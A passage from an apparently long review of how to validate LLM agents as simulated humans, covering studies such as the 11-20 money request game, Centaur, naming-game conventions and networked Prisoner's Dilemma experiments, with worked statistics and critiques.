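Without extra training, the blind agents did worse than someone who answered 50% for every product and price, which can never be off by more than 50 percentage points. Unblinding reduced the average error to 40 percentage points, which is still too large for setting prices. Training on human answers helped far more. Unblinding helped most when the training data were mixed, probably because it let the model distinguish the experiment from the purchase records.

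The comparison between prompts is also confounded, because the blind prompt gives the LLM the role of a customer, while the unblinded one gives it the role of an expert in predicting customer behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from switching from simulation to forecasting. To separate the effect of the role from the effect of disclosing the randomisation, researchers would also have to test a customer prompt that discloses it and an expert prompt that doesn't.

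Both remedies have drawbacks. Fine-tuning requires answers from a human experiment on a similar question, and the products that Gui and Toubia held back for testing came from the same survey as those they trained on. A new population or a different kind of decision would be a harder test. Unblinding gives the LLM knowledge that no participant has, and it doesn't suit a simulation in which agents interact. The program can't truthfully tell a resident of Dewberry Hollow that the newspaper's figure is random, because the figure depends on how many other residents fell ill.

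### Agents that know too much

LLMs can state many facts that the people they represent do not know. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) repeated four classic studies with simulated participants. Recent models reproduced the established findings in three of them, including Milgram's experiment on obedience. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, in which people's individual guesses are often far off but their average or median is close to the truth. In that study, the people simulated by some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, were unrealistically accurate, which Aher and colleagues call a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

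Information can seem less effective than it is when agents know more than the people they represent, because they have less to learn from it. Suppose people expect 6% inflation, agents expect 3.5%, and both see a forecast of 3%. If agents give the forecast the same weight as people do, 0.4, people lower their expectations by 1.2 percentage points and agents by only 0.2.

Expert knowledge from an LLM's training data can also change how an agent responds to a message. The data include the fact that people can spread some viruses before they have symptoms, so a simulated resident may stay at home while feeling well. A real resident who has never heard of this would see no reason to. In a simulation set in January 2020, agents might take the first reports of COVID-19 more seriously than people did, because the LLM was trained on text about what happened in March.

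A modeller can look for such knowledge by giving people and agents the same short quiz before the treatment and comparing how often they give each wrong answer. Agents may also mention facts they shouldn't know when they explain their choices, though they can use a fact without mentioning it. Writing a mistaken belief into the persona might correct the starting point, but it risks the same focalism as stating a rival's price. An agent told that it believes 1% of the town is infected may treat a notice with a figure of 4% as a correction, and respond more strongly than a resident who had never thought about the figure. So the modeller would have to compare the updating weights again after changing the persona.

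## Comparing choices in games and other decision tasks

An economic game is an experiment in which each player's payment depends on the choices of everyone taking part. Economists have used such games for decades to study fairness, trust and strategic thinking, so there are plenty of human results to compare agents with. The rules and payoffs are exact, so a modeller can give agents the same task as people and calculate what every choice earns. Games also record choices rather than the opinions or intentions collected in surveys. But the comparison is imperfect because people usually play for real money, while an LLM's payoff is only a number in the prompt.

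The economist John Horton made an early case for this approach in a 2023 paper on "Homo silicus". Economists reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who is perfectly rational. Horton proposed using LLMs in the same way, by giving a simulated person money, information and preferences and seeing what they choose. The four studies that Aher and colleagues repeated in 2022 included the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The simulated players behaved much as people do, unlike the simulated participants in the crowd-estimation task, who were unnaturally accurate.

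However, LLMs may have learned famous games from their training text. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, prompted several models to state the rules of two games. The models' answers were correct 75% to 100% of the time for the well-known game of guessing two-thirds of the average, but almost never for the more obscure 11-20 money request game. The second game is therefore the better test, although a model that cannot state its rules may still have been trained on its results.

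### The 11-20 money request game

Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the game in 2012 to measure how many steps ahead people think, which economists call level-k reasoning. A level-0 player asks for 20, the largest safe amount. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, which would earn 39. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on.

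Perfectly rational players who expected the same of each other would reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Asking for x earns on average

x + 20 × P(the other player asks for x + 1)

Asking for 20 always earns 20, so in equilibrium every other number that players use must also earn 20 on average. For 19 to do so, the other player must ask for 20 with a probability of 1/20, or 5%. For 18 to do so, the other must ask for 19 with a probability of 10%, and the rest follow in the same way. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, reproduce the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's students. The table shows them next to the equilibrium and GPT-4's choices in Gao and colleagues' test, all in per cent:

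| Shekels requested | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 108 students | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Most students thought two or three steps ahead. Three was best, because asking for 17 would have earned an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels against these students, more than any other request.

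Gao and colleagues had eight LLMs play the game 1,000 times each in early 2024. Most models nearly always chose 19 or 20. GPT-4 chose 19 every time, so a population of GPT-4 agents would never win a bonus. GPT-3.5's answers varied more than the students' did, but partly because it got the rules wrong, sometimes choosing 15 with the explanation that this was the most it could get. All these models are now old, and their behaviour was not stable at the time. Between April and October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet went from nearly always choosing 20 to nearly always choosing 19.

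In a variant called the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same, but 47% of students asked for 19, up from 12%. GPT-4 still asked for 19 every time. A modeller who tested only this variant would have seen GPT-4 give the most common human answer, and might have missed that it gives the same answer whatever the rules.

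### Repairing the fit with prompts and training

Gao and colleagues tried many ways to bring the models closer to the students. They measured the remaining difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares of people and agents that choose option k, and mₖ is the average of pₖ and qₖ,

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / mₖ)

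It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

| What the LLM received | Model | Divergence from students |
|---|---|---|
| The rules only | GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| The rules and a request to think step by step | GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| The rules and the role of a human player | GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| The rules in Chinese | GPT-4 | 0.56 |
| Three example answers (two versions) | GPT-4 | 0.39 and 0.48 |
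| The article that reports the students' choices | GPT-4 | 0.13 |
| Extra training on the students' choices | GPT-4o | 0.01 |

Demographic personas based on 143 new American participants did not help either. When the prompt included example answers, the models tended to copy them.

Only the last method produced choices that a statistical test could not distinguish from the students'. But Gao and colleagues had trained that model on the same 108 choices they compared it with, along with reasons they had reconstructed from the article. As they point out, this is calibration and does not show how the model would play a different game. Retrieving the article has the same weakness because the article contains the answers.

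### Agents built from a theory

Manning and Horton looked for prompts that would carry over to new games. Their example is a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $20 to give to another. Suppose people give between $6 and $9. An agent told to pick a random number from 6 to 9 fits these data perfectly but is useless when there is only $5 to share. An agent told that it is "self-interested but fair" might fit both games. Both prompts would pass a test on held-out answers from the $20 game, so that test could not distinguish them.

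For the 11-20 game, they wrote ten prompts based on level-k reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and gave them to GPT-4o. They then calculated which mixture of the ten best matched the students' choices in the original game. In that mixture, 47% of agents were prompted to think one to three steps ahead, 34% to vary between zero and five, and most of the rest to choose low numbers at random or play safe.

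Next, they ran the same mixture on the cycle version and on a "costless" version, in which any request below 20 pays 17 plus a possible bonus. They measured error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also 0 for identical distributions but has no upper limit:

| Agents | Original game (used for fitting) | Costless version | Cycle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra instructions | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
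| Mixture of reasoning levels | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

For comparison, they also fitted prompts that had nothing to do with strategy. Agents that each picked a fixed number matched the original game perfectly, but on both variants they did worse than GPT-4o with no instructions. When the prompts named historical figures, the procedure gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar and fitted the original game poorly.

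Manning and Horton then tested the mixture on 955 people who played four new games with smaller numbers. Its error was 53% to 73% lower than GPT-4o's with no instructions. In two of the games, it predicted the new players' choices better than the original students' choices did, so human data from a very similar game can also be an imperfect predictor.

The largest test covered a family of 883,320 games, which differ in the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. Some reward undercutting the other player, while others reward choosing the same number. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random and collected choices from 4,249 people, about three per game. To compare two sets of predictions, A and B, they calculated

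Λ = average of [ln P_A(actual choice) − ln P_B(actual choice)]

If A gave a 30% probability to the number a player picked and B gave it 20%, A did 1.5 times as well for that player. Raising e to the power of Λ gives the typical ratio over all the games:

| Mixture of reasoning levels compared with | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra instructions | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model, an established model of strategic thinking | 1.48 |
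| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Treating every number as equally likely | 1.22 |

Treating every number as equally likely (last row) also did better than each of the other three alternatives, for example by a factor of 1.54 / 1.22 = 1.26 for GPT-4o with no instructions. The mixture's advantage over those three therefore comes partly from how badly they did, although it was the only one to beat an uninformed guess. The number it rated most likely was the player's actual choice 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for a number picked at random.

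This is some of the best evidence that agents can predict choices in games they were not fitted to. Manning and Horton built the agents months before they designed the games, and registered the predictions before collecting the human data. Because they drew the games at random from a larger family, the average result applies to that whole family, though not to games outside it. Both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations.

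### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Another approach is to train an LLM on human choices from many different experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on a dataset called Psych-101. It contains over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, on subjects from risk-taking to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The resulting model, Centaur, is given the instructions for a task and a participant's choices so far, then predicts the next choice. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants excluded from the training data better than cognitive models that psychologists had designed for that task.

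In the 11-20 game, Gao and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.20 between Centaur and the students. That was about half the figure for the best of the eight models that received only the rules (0.39), but it was still statistically significant. The game was outside the main focus of Centaur's training data, Psych-101, which focuses on individual learning and decision-making. Its creators planned to add more economic games later.

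Other critics doubt that Centaur's success on tasks like those it was trained on comes from following the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one version, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. If Centaur were following the instructions, it should have predicted only J, but it still predicted people's real choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the participant's earlier choices, Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on two of the four.

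People's choices follow patterns, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without any information about the task. Suppose residents of the town with the daily infection notice repeat yesterday's decision nine days out of ten. A model that always predicts a repeat is right 90% of the time, even though its predictions don't depend on the notice. In a simulation, its residents would never change their behaviour. Accurate prediction of the next choice is therefore weak evidence that a model can generate realistic behaviour by itself.

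Liu and Ding's results show that a model can beat the cognitive models without following the instructions. The results don't quite support their conclusion that Centaur does not truly understand instructions, because it did significantly better with the original prompts on all four tasks and so must have made some use of the instructions. Musslick, Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested prediction and generation separately and concluded that Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for participants.

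Other critics question what Centaur explains. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset but disputes the model's value for theory, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour is a sign of matching their mental processes. These objections matter more for testing a new policy than for predicting choices under familiar conditions.

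Centaur's creators do not seem to have published a formal reply. Pirolli notes that they weakened their claim to a unified model of cognition between the preprint and the published version. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) makes a more practical case for the model. AI agents designed fifty experiments, ran each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. These theories could generalise to ten experiments with real people. This use requires less of Centaur because each theory is ultimately tested against human data.

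### Telling agents how to reason

Prompts can also supply the reasoning that agents lack. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) supplements the usual instructions with a description of the whole experiment, including the conditions the agent is not in ("context formation"), and guidance on how to think about the decision ("context navigation").

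The main test is a game in which four customers decide one after another whether to buy a product that is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability. Waiting costs money, and each earlier purchase makes the wait longer. In one condition, no customer knows what the product is worth. In the other, about half do, so a queue suggests the product is good and an empty shop suggests it is bad. Uninformed people in this second condition buy less often when there is no queue than they do in the first, and a longer queue deters them less.

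With the usual instructions, GPT-4o agents ignored what the queue might reveal. They compared the product's average value with the cost of waiting, and bought only when there was no queue. Describing both conditions produced the first effect but not the second. Both appeared once the prompt also told agents to start from a belief, consider what the visible cue suggests, and update the belief. The table gives the effects of having informed customers, as coefficients from a statistical model of the decision to buy:

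| | Buying when there is no queue | Response to a longer queue |
|---|---|---|
| Original participants | −1.14 | 0.85 |
| Two later human replications | −0.84 and −1.09 | 0.22 and 0.69 |
| Agents with the usual instructions | 0.59 | −0.97 |
| Agents with both additions | −0.42 | 1.60 |

Kong and colleagues count this as a successful replication because both effects have the right sign and are statistically significant, although the first effect is half the smallest human estimate and the second is nearly twice the largest.

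With both additions, four models, including GPT-5, reproduced the main findings of this game, as well as those of a crowdfunding game and Gui and Toubia's study of grocery prices. For the price study, describing the experiment was enough. GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests that its simulated shoppers had refused free products because they took a price of zero for a mistake.

The instructions on how to reason came from each study's own explanation of its results. In the crowdfunding game, for example, the prompt told agents to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Agents that follow a theory will tend to behave as it predicts, even if people don't reason that way, so the match with human behavior can't confirm the theory. For new experiments, Kong and colleagues suggest basing the instructions on pilot studies, such as recordings of people thinking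 aloud, or on the theory under investigation. Only pilot studies would provide independent evidence about how people reason. Manning and Horton's test is more convincing on this point because they fixed their prompts before the new games existed.

Kong and colleagues also argue that GPT-4o was not simply recalling the queue study, because it would then have succeeded with the usual instructions. This argument is not conclusive, since a fuller description of the experiment could also help the model recall the study.

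### Saying one thing and doing another

People often act against their stated views. A simulation that gives agents attitudes from a survey and then lets them act has to reproduce this inconsistency. In Li and Ji's climate study, one LLM's agents followed their beliefs much more closely than people did. Park and colleagues' digital twins suggest a similar gap between attitudes and actions, since interviews and survey answers helped the twins predict what people would say but not how they would play games for money.

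*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, a benchmark of security and privacy studies published in February 2026, shows that agents can be too consistent. One test measures whether people give a website more truthful information when it links to a privacy policy. When personas described a general attitude to privacy, agents treated it as a fixed rule, and at least 99 of 100 gave false information with or without the link. When personas described how the person would likely react to this kind of situation, all 100 agents gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it. However, writing such personas requires some idea of how people react, which is what the simulation is supposed to find out.

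People's choices about privacy can be inconsistent with each other, even when no stated attitude is involved. In another experiment in the benchmark, people who received an anonymous $10 gift card tended to keep it when offered a $12 card that could be traced to them, while people who started with the traceable card tended to keep that one. No fixed dollar value for privacy explains both choices, so an agent with stable preferences would get one of them wrong.

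The benchmark's average scores, 66 for attitudes and 56 for behaviour, are not comparable. If a behaviour is r times as common in the condition that should increase it, the score for r between 1 and 100 is

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

Agents that ignore the difference between conditions score 50. If 70% of people disclose something in one condition and 50% in the other, agents that reproduce this exactly score 54. A score above 95 requires the behaviour to be more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other. The score rises with the size of the agents' effect in the right direction, whether or not people show an effect that large. The lower average for behaviour is therefore no evidence that agents imitate actions less well than attitudes.

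Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones, with an overall average of 50 for GPT-4.1 and 61 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The paper suggests that more capable models may be worse at imitating careless decisions, as with the unnaturally accurate crowds in Aher and colleagues' study. The scoring formula makes this hard to judge.

None of the benchmark's 30 tests compares an agent's stated attitudes with the same agent's behavior. In a direct test, researchers would ask people and their agents about an attitude, later offer them a related choice, and compare the correlation between attitude and choice in the two groups. They would run the agents both with and without their earlier answer in the prompt, because an LLM may treat a stated attitude as an instruction.

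### From the game to the town

Passing a game test supports a claim about that game, the kind of people who played it and the prompt the researchers used. The prompt matters because reformatting a persona can greatly change how often agents cooperate. Testing a random sample of games from a family can extend the claim to the whole family, but not to another kind of decision. For example, Manning and Horton's players chose one number, once, against a stranger, whereas a resident with a cough has to consider an employer, neighbours and the previous day's decision.

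Staying at home with a light cough may still resemble a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. A modeller could tune agents on such games and then use them in the town. To show that the tuning transfers, the modeller would fix the agents, register their predictions of how many real residents will stay at home with and without the notice, and only then collect the human data. The tuned agents' predictions would need to be closer to the real figures than those of the same LLM without tuning. If both do equally well, tuning on the games did not improve the predictions, however accurate they are.

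Intermediate tests can show where transfer fails. The modeller could first change the payoffs, then use a different game with the same conflict between private cost and public benefit, and then present that conflict as a choice about whether to stay home with a cough and lose a day's pay. If the agents match people in all but the last test, the problem is more likely to be how they interpret the situation than how they weigh costs and benefits.

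## Validating what emerges when agents interact

Surveys, experiments and most game tests examine agents one or two at a time. In a full simulation of a town, each resident's decision changes what the others face the next day, so agents that pass these tests can still produce a town that behaves unlike a real one. Agents that decide quite differently from people can also produce a realistic epidemic or level of cooperation.

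### How small errors grow

Suppose 50% of infected people stay at home, but only 45% of infected agents do. The error is just within the five-point margin set for the town, but it means that infected agents go out 10% more often (55% against 50%). If each infected person passes the virus to 1.1 others, each infected agent passes it to 1.21. Ignoring immunity, the tenth round of transmission produces 2.6 new cases per original case among people (1.1¹⁰) and 6.7 among agents (1.21¹⁰).

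Slips of this kind are easy to make. When Williams and Hosseinichimeh changed the prompt so that a resident "learns" about the virus instead of "knows" about it, significantly more residents stayed at home. Changing "knows" to "is aware of" made no significant difference.

Feedback can also shrink an error. When simulated cases rise, so does the figure in the notice, which keeps more agents at home and slows the virus. Testing agents individually doesn't show whether feedback will enlarge or shrink an error overall.

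Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that agents can resemble people at first but diverge from them as they interact. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game, using small open-weight LLMs (models whose developers publish the trained parameters). In the first round, before the agents had seen each other's choices, eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people, who start at around half their money. By the last round, people's contributions have typically fallen to about 15%. No model matched that, and seven ended up contributing more than they had at the start. Most of these models would have passed a test of first-round choices alone, though larger models might do better over the full game.

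Agents that share an LLM also tend to share its mistakes, whereas different people's mistakes partly cancel out. If the errors of any two agents correlate at ρ, the average of n agents is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five.

Some biases appear only once agents have a history with one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game, in which randomly paired players each pick a word, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. The agents remembered only their last five games. In a version with two words, the letters M and Q, agents with no history showed no significant preference. But after one particular pair of mismatches, they picked M 85% of the time. When the letters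 in that history were swapped, they picked Q only 45% of the time. Populations therefore tended to settle on one letter, although a test of single agents with no history would have found no bias.

### Realistic cooperation from unrealistic players

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) provides the clearest case of LLM agents matching human behaviour collectively but not individually. The paper repeats, with LLM agents, a large experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma for many rounds with their neighbours on a network. One network was a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each.

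In each round, a player chose green (cooperate) or brown (defect) towards all neighbours at once. Two neighbours who both chose green earned 7 points each. If only one chose brown, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing. If both chose brown, neither earned anything. In a control condition, the organisers reshuffled everyone's neighbours after each round. Theory suggested that the uneven network would encourage cooperation, but people cooperated about equally on both networks.

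The agents received the same rules and played on the same networks, with the same sequence of reshuffles. The prompts kept the colour names to make the game harder to recognise. The prompts also described the agents' neighbours as human, which substantially affected how the agents behaved.

Nine open-weight LLMs produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the one closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, for the rest of the study. Choosing a model this way is a form of calibration, so its match on the lattice is weak evidence, and the uneven network and the reshuffled conditions are fairer tests.

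In aggregate, the agents matched people fairly well. As among people, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it was similar on both fixed networks. Across the four conditions, the simulated and human cooperation curves correlated at 0.44 to 0.62, although the round-to-round changes correlated at only 0.15 to 0.36.

The match was worse for individuals. The table gives the average percentage of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets:

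| Condition | People | Agents | Ratio of SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) | 0.41 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) | 0.94 |
| Lattice, reshuffled neighbours | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) | 0.22 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled neighbours | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) | 0.43 |

The agents were far too alike in three conditions. In the fourth, their spread was about right but their average was nine points too low. Qwen3 32B, the second-best model, also produced too little variety.

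Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared these results with those of players who flip a weighted coin, cooperating at the average human rate whatever their neighbours do. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the coin-flippers were closer than the LLM agents to the human distribution (a Wasserstein distance of 0.074 against the agents' 0.091). They were also closer on the reshuffled lattice (0.125 against 0.136), but not on the reshuffled uneven network (0.126 against 0.109). The comparison favours the coin-flippers, since they start with the correct average. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the agents' low average accounts for their entire distance.

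The largest errors were in conditional cooperation, the way a player's choice depends on their own last move and on how many neighbours cooperated. On the fixed lattice, after an agent had cooperated, its probability of cooperating again typically differed from the human probability by 40 percentage points. After an agent had defected, having more neighbours who cooperated had the opposite effect to the one seen in humans. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced the 40-point error to 26 points, so a lack of randomness explains only part of the error.

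These errors matter if a modeller wants to plan an intervention, such as seating cooperative players together. Its effect depends on how people respond to cooperative neighbours, which these agents get wrong. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that an aggregate match may help with forecasts under conditions close to the original experiment, but not with designing interventions.

### Epidemics, opinions, herding and polarisation

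Few simulations have such detailed human data to compare with. Most modellers choose a collective pattern known from real life and check whether it appears in the simulation.

Williams and colleagues tested their simulation by the shape of its epidemic curve. When the residents of Dewberry Hollow had no information about health, the virus infected almost everyone in a single wave. The peak was lower when they knew their own symptoms. When they also had the newspaper's figures, it was lower still, and the epidemic lasted twice as long. In a larger town of 1,000 agents, the virus came in one wave when each case initially led to three others, and in several waves when it led to 2 or 2.5. Real pandemics also come in waves, but almost any simulated residents who retreat when cases rise and return when they fall can produce them. A modeller would also have to compare the height and timing of the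 waves with those of real ones.

Simulations of opinion change have failed to reproduce lasting disagreement about facts, a basic human pattern. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang and colleagues had agents discuss topics such as climate change. The agents drifted towards the scientifically accurate view, even if their personas initially rejected it. Opinions stayed divided when the researchers prompted agents to favour information that confirmed their beliefs. That instruction makes the result more realistic, but it also builds in much of what the simulation was supposed to explain.

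Agents can also exaggerate a real effect. OASIS, a social media simulator that Yang and colleagues released in 2024, reproduced herding, in which people's ratings follow earlier ratings. But its agents followed earlier ratings more than people do, particularly when a comment already had a dislike.

Polarisation shows how much a collective result can depend on the personas. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, simulated a platform like Twitter with 500 agents built from American election survey data. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed, and the other half favoured posts from the opposing party. Agents could repost a post or share a news story, and after a repost they could follow the author. The study measured segregation with the E-I index,

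E-I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties

which is −1 when nobody follows anyone from the other party. On the real Twitter, 20% to 33% of partisan ties crossed party lines, which corresponds to an index between −0.60 and −0.34. The agents formed almost no such ties.

Michailidis and Santos then deleted the party label and the lists of people and groups that an agent "loves" or "hates" from the personas. This significantly increased ties between parties. Deleting the same lines only from the public profiles that other agents see made little difference. The researchers conclude that the LLM treats descriptions of a person as instructions.

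This is good evidence that the segregation came largely from the personas, at least with GPT-4o mini, the only model tested. It weakens earlier conclusions that online networks polarise whatever the platform does. But it doesn't show which persona is right, since many real voters do love or hate particular politicians. Deleting persona lines until the index reaches the human range would calibrate the simulation without validating it.

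### Did the agents invent a convention or remember one?

In their main naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues had groups of 24 agents choose from ten letters. All four models they tested reached a shared convention, three of them within 15 rounds. No agent knew that it belonged to a group or saw anyone's choices except its partners'. The winning letter varied between runs, although some letters won more often than others. Human groups in laboratory naming games also settle on a shared name. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people, but a reader could easily take the result as evidence that agents form norms as people do.

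*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises two objections. One is that the program favours agreement, because after a match it limits an agent's options to the word that matched. The more important objection is that LLMs were trained on text about such games and may be reproducing the known result. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 LLMs and asked each one ten times what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

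In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the cutting of options as a standard part of the naming game. It helps a pair to agree, but different pairs may agree on different words, so it does not guarantee agreement across the group. Their answers to the leakage argument are:

- When asked, every model assumed it was playing against one opponent. The strategy it recommended, sticking to the first word that works, would keep a large group divided.
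- Groups tend to favour certain words even when single agents have no preference.
- A small minority that always uses another word can overturn a convention, although a player who recognised the game would stick with the established word.
- Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned a convention without any such minority.

The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were heading for an ending they remembered. It is weaker evidence about where their individual habits came from. In one set of games with two words, agents repeated a word 99.4% of the time if it had succeeded in their first game, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had failed. The LLMs that Barrie and Törnberg questioned also recommended repeating a success. The habit may therefore come from training text, while the agreement arises from interaction.

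Asking models whether they recognise a game can't establish whether prior knowledge explains their behaviour, because recognition did not predict behaviour in Bin Tareaf's tests. People can also know a game, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students reach the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than others.

A better test changes the game so that the remembered result is no longer the best choice. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game by guaranteeing responders 40 points out of 100 if they rejected an offer, so they should refuse anything below 40. Of 12 models, only the one with special training in reasoning did. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which resembles the usual human threshold of about a third, even though rejecting those offers would have earned it more. In the naming game, conventions still formed when the payoffs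 rewarded mismatches. Bin Tareaf counts this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the agents weren't responding to the payoffs.

Effects of the set-up can also look like recall. In Bin Tareaf's first version of the naming game, all agents saw the ten names in the same order. With five models, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, agents using these models needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention, so some negotiation took place. They still chose the same name, which suggests a shared preference for it. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent in every game, so name order doesn't explain their result.

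Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no LLM has seen and showing that agents and people behave alike in it. For example, a match could count only if neither player used that word in the previous game. Repeating a successful word would then fail, and there would be no published results showing what groups do instead. The modeller would register the agents' results, then recruit human groups and compare how quickly each reaches a pattern, which patterns occur and how large a minority it takes to change them. The last measure can be hard to match. Human groups have abandoned a convention once a committed minority reached 21% to 25%, but Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for only seven models, and none of those thresholds fell in that range. If agents match people in the familiar game but not in the new one, recall is the likelier explanation. A match in both games would rule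 out leakage of known results as the explanation for the success.

### From individuals to the whole town

Testing in stages helps a modeller find where a simulation goes wrong. For the town with the daily notice, the stages could be:

1. Test residents alone. Show people and agents the same notices, with and without a cough, and compare how many stay at home. The modeller should fix the list of situations in advance, because agents' own behaviour determines which ones they meet in the simulation. In Bin Tareaf's original ultimatum game, seven of nine models never received an offer that could distinguish a remembered threshold from a calculated one.
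2. Test pairs. Let a friend invite a resident with a cough to dinner, and compare people's and agents' replies to a friend who insists and one who backs down. This is the equivalent of checking conditional cooperation.
3. Run the whole town at the size the claim covers. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes naming games with two words in which larger populations increasingly favoured one of them. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word, so results from a small group may not carry over.
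4. Compare several patterns at once, such as the height of the peak, the number of waves, the length of the epidemic and the spread of days at home across residents. Errors that cancel out in the peak are less likely to cancel out in all the others.
5. Hold out one pattern, such as the second wave, while adjusting the simulation to match the others.

The third stage also needs realistic surroundings. Li and Tao point out that the same people can produce different collective outcomes under different recommendation algorithms, voting rules or enforcement. In the town, the surroundings include who meets whom, when the newspaper appears and whether employers allow sick leave. If a policy works by changing sick leave, a simulation that only lets residents talk to one another can't represent it properly. The modeller should check the surroundings against data too, and vary them in the robustness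 audit.

### Does the LLM add anything?

A modeller should also replace the LLM agents with simple rules and run the same tests. If the rules do equally well, the LLM agents' match to collective behaviour is no evidence that the LLM has captured anything more about people than the rules have.

Simple rules are enough to produce a convention. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the minimal naming game, in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words; otherwise, the listener adds it. Bin Tareaf found that this model took a median of 2,076 interactions to reach agreement, and that LLM agents with shuffled lists were 2 to 28 times faster. Only data from human groups could establish whether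 this speed is realistic.

The rules also help pinpoint what an LLM does differently. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) uses an LLM as the listener and measures how often it departs from the minimal game in two ways. The LLM may reject a word already on its list, or adopt an unfamiliar word at once and discard the rest. A modeller could estimate the same two rates for people.

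In some tests, simple rules matched human behavior better than LLMs did. Bin Tareaf's public goods game included a rule-based player that contributes more when others do. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7% of the money, close to the human decline that ten of 11 LLMs failed to reproduce. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated in 20% to 50% of rounds. A simple learning rule cooperated in 42%, but none of the 12 LLMs fell within the human range.

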